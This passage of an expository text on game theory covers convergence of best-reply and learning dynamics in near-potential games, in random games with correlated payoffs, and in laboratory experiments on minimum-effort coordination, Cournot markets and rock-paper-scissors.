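Candogan and colleagues study what happens if players don't ignore small gains. They define the distance between two games as the largest difference, over all single switches, between the mover's gain in one game and its gain in the other. Because this compares gains and not payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma is at distance zero from a common-interest game. The distance from a game to the nearest exact potential game is the smallest $\delta$ that any choice of $P$ can achieve. Finding that nearest game is a convex optimisation problem, because the condition that gains sum to zero around every loop is a set of linear equations.

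With two players and two strategies each, we can find the distance by hand. The changes in any potential add up to zero around the loop of four profiles, so the mismatches must add up to the sum of the gains. The best we can do is spread them evenly over the four moves. In the example, the gains of 1, 1, 1 and 37 add up to 40, so no potential has a $\delta$ below 10.

Let $h$ be the number of strategy profiles. Candogan and colleagues prove that if each turn goes to a randomly chosen player, who makes a better or best reply, play eventually visits only $h\delta$-equilibria, with probability one. To see why, suppose play keeps returning to a profile where some player can gain by switching. That switch is part of a loop of improving moves with at most $h$ steps. The changes in $P$ around the loop add up to zero, and each gain exceeds the change in $P$ by at most $\delta$, so the gains add up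 to at most $h\delta$. Since no gain is negative, no single gain exceeds $h\delta$.

The gain of 37 in the example is close to this limit of 40. Many small moves can each lower $P$ by nearly $\delta$, and a single move can then recover the whole loss.

The bound grows quickly with the size of the game. It is $9\delta$ for two players with three strategies each and $1{,}024\delta$ for ten players with two each. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the ten-player bound rules nothing out unless $\delta$ is below about 0.001. Players who ignore gains of up to $\delta$ reach a $\delta$-equilibrium in a game of any size.

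An ordinal potential isn't enough for this kind of robustness. Candogan and colleagues give an example in which $\theta$ is a small positive number:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | $\theta$, 2 |

All improvement paths stop at (B,B), and the game has an ordinal potential. Even when $\theta$ is tiny, replacing it with $-\theta$ lets the row player gain $\theta$ by leaving (B,B), and play then cycles through all four profiles. At one of them, (B,A), the column player can gain 2, however small $\theta$ is. The gains around the loop add up to about 4 in both versions, so both are at a distance of about 1 from the nearest exact potential game.

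### Noise and memory

Candogan and colleagues also prove results for logit response, the noisy rule with temperature $T$, and for fictitious play. In the table, $n$ is the number of players and $P$ is the potential of a game at distance $\delta$.

| Process | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Better or best replies | Play visits only $h\delta$-equilibria |
| Logit response at temperature $T$ | The share of time at each profile is within $\delta(h-1)/T$ of its share in the potential game |
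| Logit response as $T$ approaches zero | Play concentrates on profiles where $P$ is within $4\delta(h-1)$ of its maximum, all of which are $4h\delta$-equilibria |
| Fictitious play | The records approach mixed profiles where $P$ is at least as high as at the worst $n\delta$-equilibrium |

The first logit bound comes from comparing individual choices. A mismatch of $\delta$ changes the probability of any choice by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/T}$. The long-run share of a profile depends on products of $h-1$ such probabilities, so these factors multiply. As $T$ falls towards zero, the bound on the shares rises above 1 and becomes useless, so that case needs a separate result. In the three-by-three example, the highest payoff is 9 and the next highest is 7. Play with vanishing noise is therefore certain to favour the 9 if $32\delta<2$, or $\delta<1/16$. This is much stricter than the condition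 $\delta<1$, which keeps all the improving moves unchanged.

For fictitious play, the bound uses the number of players, $n$, instead of the number of profiles. If any player could gain more than $n\delta$ against the current records, and the records are long enough, the next round raises the expected potential. This can't continue forever, so the records keep returning to the set of $n\delta$-equilibria, and between visits the potential can't fall below its lowest value on that set. This result is weak if the game's equilibria have very different potentials. But if there are finitely many equilibria and $\delta$ is small enough, the records end up near one of them, in a neighbourhood that shrinks to nothing as $\delta$ approaches zero.

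In one of their examples, two colleagues each choose to work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. They receive the same payoff, which is highest, at 90 each, when both work. The exception is when both shirk in the same place, which gives the row player 1 and the column player −1. Replacing these payoffs with 0 gives a common-interest game at distance 1. The original game has nine profiles, and its only 9-equilibrium is for both to work, so better and best replies must lead there. This also follows more simply because payoffs in the same row or column of the common-interest game differ by at least 12, so a mismatch of 1 can't reverse any improving move. Under fictitious play, each colleague eventually works at least 88% of the time.

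### Payoffs that coincide in some cells

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, study a different kind of partial agreement. In each cell, independently, the two players receive the same random payoff with probability $p$ and two independent random payoffs otherwise. With $K$ strategies each, the average number of pure equilibria is

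$$p\,\frac{K^2}{2K-1}+(1-p),$$

or about $pK/2$ in a large game. With independent payoffs ($p=0$), best replies rarely reach an equilibrium in large games. But Mimun and colleagues prove that for any fixed $p$ above zero, even 0.01, the chance that they do approaches 1 as $K$ grows.

The path often stops at cells where both players receive the same payoff. Suppose the row player has just moved to the best of the $K$ payoffs in a column. If the column player receives the same amount there, it is higher than the $K-1$ new payoffs in the row about half the time, which makes the cell an equilibrium. Each move therefore has at least about a $p/2$ chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the path usually stops within about $2/p$ moves. Entering a cycle typically takes on the order of $\sqrt K$ moves, as it does with independent payoffs, so in a large enough game the path nearly always reaches an equilibrium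 before it enters a cycle.

A rough calculation from these two rates gives the chances in the table.

| Strategies per player | Average number of equilibria, $p=0.1$ | Chance of reaching one, $p=0$ | Chance of reaching one, $p=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 17% | about 60% |
| 1,000 | 51 | 5.5% | nearly 90% |
| 10,000 | 501 | 1.8% | about 98% |

Mimun and colleagues' proof uses runs of shared cells. After $s$ shared cells in a row, the current payoff is the highest of roughly $sK$ draws, and the chance that play continues is at most $3/(s+3)$. The proof also works if $p$ shrinks as the game grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than any power of $K$. Mimun and colleagues leave open exactly where convergence starts to fail, but the rates above suggest that it happens when $p$ is around $1/\sqrt K$.

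These games are not close to potential games in Candogan and colleagues' sense. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $p$ is less than 1, a large game almost certainly contains a loop of four profiles around which the switching players' gains add up to nearly 4. The distance to the nearest potential game is then nearly 1, which is the most that any player could gain by switching, so the bounds above are uninformative. Best replies converge because there are many equilibria, though cycles may remain. With $p=0.1$, a large game has on average at least 0.33 best-reply cycles of four profiles, but few starting points lead to them.

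### From opposed to shared interests

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) vary the correlation between two players' payoffs from −1, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to 1, where their payoffs are identical. Best-reply cycles become less common as the correlation rises. With ten strategies per player and a correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one best-reply cycle. Cycles become more common as the number of strategies grows, unless the correlation is large and positive.

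They also tested whether these cycles predict how players behave under other learning rules. For each game, they divided the number of strategies per player that belong to cycles by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. For example, a game with one equilibrium and one cycle of four profiles scores 2/3. They then simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 strategies per player, from 100 starting points each. The rules included fictitious play, replicator dynamics, reinforcement learning and a rule in which players try to anticipate each other's next move.

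The score predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted $R^2$ above 0.75 in every case. The correlation is across groups of games, where the games in each group have the same numbers and lengths of cycles, so it doesn't determine what will happen in a particular game. Some rules failed to converge even in games without cycles, and fictitious play often converged to mixed equilibria in games where best replies would cycle.

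Learners who don't converge usually don't follow the best-reply cycle either. Their play is typically chaotic, and Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles are a sign of a more complicated payoff structure that makes learning harder. The sizes of the payoffs also matter, because a learner may leave the cycle by choosing a strategy with a payoff of 15 over a best reply with a payoff of 16. When Pangallo and colleagues replaced every best-reply payoff with 1 and all others with 0, the prediction became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play.

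### How rare are cycles when interests nearly coincide?

Matching Pennies with a tiny stake shows that nearly shared interests can produce a cycle, but most such games don't have one. In a cycle of four profiles, each move must benefit the mover, so it cannot lower $P$ by $\delta$ or more. Since $P$ returns to its starting value, its values at the four profiles, which form the corners of a rectangle in the payoff table, must all lie within $3\delta$ of each other.

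Suppose each player has ten strategies, $P$ is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 at each profile, and $\delta=0.001$. The chance that four values lie within 0.003 of each other is about one in nine million. There are 2,025 rectangles, so at most about one game in 4,500 has a four-profile cycle of improving moves. In the game where everyone receives 0, all the values of $P$ are equal, so every rectangle has four values within 0.003 of each other, and any stake, however small, can start a cycle.

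## Do people in experiments adjust by best replies?

People in experiments usually move towards a best reply, but how often they choose the exact best reply depends on the game. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax reported in 2016 that 96% of decisions in a coordination experiment on networks were best replies to the current situation. In a Cournot market described below, where subjects could choose any quantity from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01, only about 5% were. These figures measure how often individual decisions match the best-reply rule. Other experiments test whether play converges or which equilibrium it reaches, and a theory may predict these outcomes correctly even if nobody follows its rule exactly.

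### The minimum-effort game

The best-known evidence on which equilibrium people reach comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In their game, a team produces only as much as its least hard-working member allows. Each subject chose an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

$$0.20\,\min(e_1,\ldots,e_n)-0.10\,e_i+0.60.$$

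If everyone chooses 7, each receives \$1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each receives \$0.70. A subject who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 receives \$0.10. The best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others, so there are seven pure equilibria, in each of which everyone chooses the same effort.

Students in groups of 14 to 16 chose effort levels at the same time, learned the group's lowest effort and then chose again. The experimenters later made effort free, then restored its cost, and finally split some groups into pairs (and in one case a group of three). The table combines results from *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) with first-round figures from *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997).

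| Treatment | First round | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 31% chose 7, 2% chose 1 | 72% at 1 by round 10 |
| Large groups, effort free | 84% chose 7 | 96% at 7 by round 5 |
| Large groups, cost restored | widely spread | 84% at 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 37% chose 7 | no clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner | widely spread | 90% at 7 by round 7 |

Best replies don't explain the fall in effort to 1 in the large groups. Suppose the lowest effort in the first round is 3 and at least two subjects choose it. Everyone's best reply is then 3, so the whole group should move to 3 and stay there. But 1 became the most common choice in every group, so some subjects must have gone below the previous minimum.

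They had a good reason if they doubted the others. Raising effort by one level costs \$0.10 and brings in \$0.20 if everyone else's effort is at least as high, so it pays only if the chance of that exceeds one half. A single partner must therefore be more than 50% likely to choose at least that level, but if there are 14 others who decide independently, each must be more than 95% likely to do so.

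Such doubts matter even if everyone understands the payoffs, so experimenters try to make sure subjects know they all have the same information. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) describes a team experiment with 606 students in early 2025, in which the researchers told subjects that everyone had identical instructions.

Crawford's 1997 model adds random deviations to a simple adjustment rule. Let $y_{t-1}$ be the group result that mattered for payoffs in the last round, such as the minimum. Leaving out a trend term that fades over time, subject $i$ chooses

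$$x_{it}=\beta_t\,y_{t-1}+(1-\beta_t)\,x_{i,t-1}+\zeta_{it},$$

where $\zeta_{it}$ is the deviation. With $\beta_t=1$ and no deviations, this is a best reply to the last round. If $\beta_t$ shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds played, it is a form of fictitious play.

When the minimum determines payoffs, deviations lower the group's choices. The lowest of 15 normally distributed deviations is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, and everyone then adjusts towards it. Crawford estimated that the deviations were large at first and shrank to zero as subjects learned to predict each other, which is why play eventually settled.

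The model also explains a second set of experiments by the same team, in which payoffs depended on the median effort in a group of nine. Upward and downward deviations roughly cancel in a median, and subjects nearly always converged to the equilibrium at their first-round median, as best replies also predict.

The treatment with free effort is a common-interest game, because everyone receives \$0.20 times the minimum plus \$0.60. If subjects moved only for a strict gain, play could stop as soon as two of them shared the lowest effort, since neither could raise the minimum alone. But raising effort could never lower a subject's payoff and might increase it, and nearly all subjects chose 7. This experience didn't help them once effort was costly again.

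### Testing the potential

Monderer and Shapley noticed that the effort game has an exact potential, 0.20 times the minimum minus 0.10 times the sum of all efforts. If all $n$ players choose $e$, it equals

$$(0.20-0.10\,n)\,e.$$

In a group of 15, the potential at a common effort $e$ is −1.3$e$, which is highest at an effort of 1. If effort is free, it is 0.20$e$, which is highest at 7. In pairs it is zero at every common effort, so it does not distinguish between the equilibria, and pairs with changing partners showed no trend. The outcomes therefore matched the predictions from maximizing the potential, but Monderer and Shapley warned that this might be a coincidence.

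Goeree and Holt (2005) designed a sharper test in *An experimental study of costly coordination*. Each subject chose an effort between 110 and 170 and received the lower of the pair's efforts, in cents, minus a cost of $c$ times their own effort. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, the best reply is to match the partner, so the cost should make no difference to subjects who best-reply to a partner's last choice or imitate it. But the potential at a common effort $e$ is $(1-2c)e$, which is highest at 170 if $c$ is below one half and at 110 if it is above.

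Each of the six sessions had ten students, who were randomly re-paired in each of ten rounds. Average effort started near the middle of the range at both costs, then rose when the cost was low and fell when it was high. Goeree and Holt used the last three rounds to estimate a noise level for a model in which players maximise the potential imperfectly, then used that estimate to predict behaviour in groups of three.

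| Game | Cost $c$ | Model's average effort | Observed average, last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, minimum | 0.25 | 154 | 159 |
| Two players, minimum | 0.75 | 126 | 126 |
| Three players, minimum | 0.1 | 154 | stuck at the upper limit, 170 |
| Three players, minimum | 0.5 | 129 | close to 129 |
| Three players, median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Three players, median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
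| Three players, median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

This is good evidence that Monderer and Shapley's match was more than a coincidence. The model predicts the direction of every cost effect, including in games not used to estimate the noise. It is less accurate about individual groups. The three high-cost sessions with pairs ended at 131, 112 and 135. The session that ended lowest had also started low, but in the model the starting point has no lasting influence.

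Subjects don't have to know about the potential to behave this way. When everyone else chooses the same effort, a subject who chooses 10 more than that loses $10c$ cents, and one who chooses 10 less loses $10(1-c)$. When $c=0.25$, the losses are 2.5 and 7.5 cents, so effort drifts upwards if people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Log-linear learning makes the same assumption, and Mäs and Nax found direct support for it, as their subjects departed from best replies less often when doing so cost them more.

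Besides mistakes, best replies to uncertain beliefs could also explain these results. Suppose a subject thinks a partner is equally likely to choose any effort from 110 to 170. The subject gains by raising effort until the chance that the partner's effort is higher falls to $c$. The best effort is then 155 when $c=0.25$ and 125 when $c=0.75$, close to the averages that subjects eventually reached. The experiment does rule out simple replies to the last partner.

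### Cournot markets that should be unstable

With four Cournot firms and linear demand, simultaneous best replies move away from the equilibrium. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested whether this happens with real people. Four students supplied each market for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. At the equilibrium, each firm sells 19.8 units, for a total of 79.2. If all four firms played exact best replies, total output would eventually alternate between 0 and 198.

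The experiment made best replies easy to find. Subjects knew the demand and costs, and a button on their screens calculated the most profitable reply to any total the others might sell. In six markets, everyone could change quantity in every round. In another six, each subject had a one-in-three chance of having to keep the previous quantity, a form of inertia that should make best replies converge.

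Neither kind of market was unstable. Total output over the last 20 rounds averaged 84.0 without the forced inertia and 82.6 with it, and in both cases it fluctuated less than in the first half.

Subjects made exact best replies in only about 5% of their decisions, and in roughly a quarter they moved in the wrong direction. In the markets without forced inertia, Huck and colleagues estimated that the average subject closed 43% of the gap to the best reply and 32% of the gap to the average quantity of the other three. The second part suggests imitation, but it cannot change total output, because the four subjects' gaps to the others' average add up to zero. If $X$ is the difference between total output and its equilibrium level, and $w$ is the share of the gap to the best reply that subjects close, then in the next round

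$$X'=\left(1-\tfrac52w\right)X.$$

With $w=1$, the multiplier is −1.5 and the market is unstable. With $w=0.43$, it is about −0.07, so most of an error disappears in one round. The market is stable for any $w$ below 0.8. Real subjects adjusted too cautiously to produce the instability, whether because they imitated others or because they were slow to change.

A longer memory, as in fictitious play, could also stabilise the market. Fictitious play predicts the overall convergence well but describes individual decisions poorly, since subjects moved away from the fictitious-play quantity almost half the time.

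What people imitate depends on what they can see. Subjects in this experiment saw only their rivals' total. *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (2013) recorded which information subjects looked up and found that those who looked at individual competitors' choices tended to copy the most successful one, which made markets more competitive. If all firms have the same unit cost and the price is above it, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so copying it raises output.

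In *Adaptation and convergence of behavior in repeated experimental Cournot games* (2000), Rassenti and colleagues studied markets with five sellers who had private information. Average total output was again slightly above the equilibrium, but it kept varying over time, and individual choices did not converge. Huck and colleagues suggest this may be because the sellers' costs differed substantially. The average is a poor guide for a seller in such a market, because the sellers' equilibrium quantities differ.

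Cox and Walker's 1998 experiment with two firms better supports Cournot's theory. According to Huck and colleagues, play converged when the best-reply curves crossed in the way that makes the equilibrium stable, and almost never came near the equilibrium when they crossed the other way. This is compatible with the four-firm result, because four firms overshoot only when they all make large adjustments at once, and smaller adjustments prevent that. When two firms' curves cross the other way, even small steps towards a best reply lead away from the equilibrium.

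Other experiments also suggest that the structure of best replies affects whether play converges. A game has strategic complementarities when higher choices by others make a player want to choose higher too. Chen and Gazzale (2004) note that play did not seem to converge in earlier experiments whose payoffs were far from having this property.

### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, so best replies to the last round never settle. In its only equilibrium, each player picks each action at random with probability one third. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 360 students played 300 rounds each, in groups of six that were randomly paired anew every round. A tie paid 1, a loss 0, and a win between 1.1 and 100, depending on the group.

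On average, students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is close to the equilibrium. But the groups cycled slowly, from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. Best replies would move in the same direction, since paper beats rock and scissors beat paper. A group completed only about five to nine cycles in 300 rounds, whereas it would have completed about 100 if everyone had chosen the best reply to the group's most common action.

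Winners tended to repeat their action. When a win paid at least 2, losers most often switched to the action that would have beaten their last opponent. Both responses are best replies to the opponent's last choice, but a person could also follow a rule of staying after a win and changing after a loss without thinking about the opponent. Wang and colleagues measured how often subjects stayed or switched after each result and used these frequencies to calculate how fast play would cycle. The calculated speeds closely matched the observed ones. A tendency to repeat actions regardless of the result could not explain the cycles.

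These reactions were far from consistent. Wang and colleagues analysed one rule under which players nearly always make both of these choices, and after a tie usually switch to the action that beats the tied one. This is close to a pure best reply to the last opponent's action. A group following the rule would complete the cycle about once every five rounds, while the real groups took more than 30.

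### Foresight and timing

As in the penalty game, a farsighted player in the effort game may accept a temporary loss to draw a partner to a better equilibrium. This makes more sense in a fixed pair than in a large group. If both partners choose 3, each receives \$0.90. A player who moves to 7 alone receives only \$0.50, but if the partner follows, both receive \$1.30 in every later round. Pairs learned only the lower of their two efforts, so the partner would not discover the move until they tried a higher effort themselves. Such foresight can explain why 90% of subjects with a fixed partner reached 7, while those with changing partners, who had the same payoffs, showed no trend.

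People can also draw conclusions from what others do before a game. Crawford describes a 1993 experiment by Van Huyck's team in which 18 subjects bid for nine places in the median-effort game. Without an auction, all six groups had settled on inefficient equilibria. With the auction, all eight groups bid the price so high that they could recover it only at the best equilibrium, which they then reached within three to five rounds. Players could infer from a high price that the others expected to coordinate well, but a rule based only on past efforts would ignore that information.

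Subjects in the effort games, in Huck and colleagues' markets without forced inertia and in Wang and colleagues' groups chose at the same time. This makes the experiments harder to compare with the theory, because the guarantee for potential games assumes that players move one at a time. Two partners with efforts of 3 and 7 would swap efforts forever if both made best replies at once. If they took turns, they would settle after one move, at 7 if the lower player moved first and at 3 if the higher one did. So people who don't follow the simultaneous path might still make best replies if they took turns.

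Timing can also affect whether cycles appear. Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins published experiments in 2014 on games similar to rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues report that persistent cycles appeared in these experiments when subjects could change their actions at any moment and saw a map of what the whole group was doing, but that there was little or no evidence of cycles when everyone chose in separate rounds. Wang and colleagues themselves found cycles in separate rounds, but these were slow enough to be hard to detect without hundreds of rounds.
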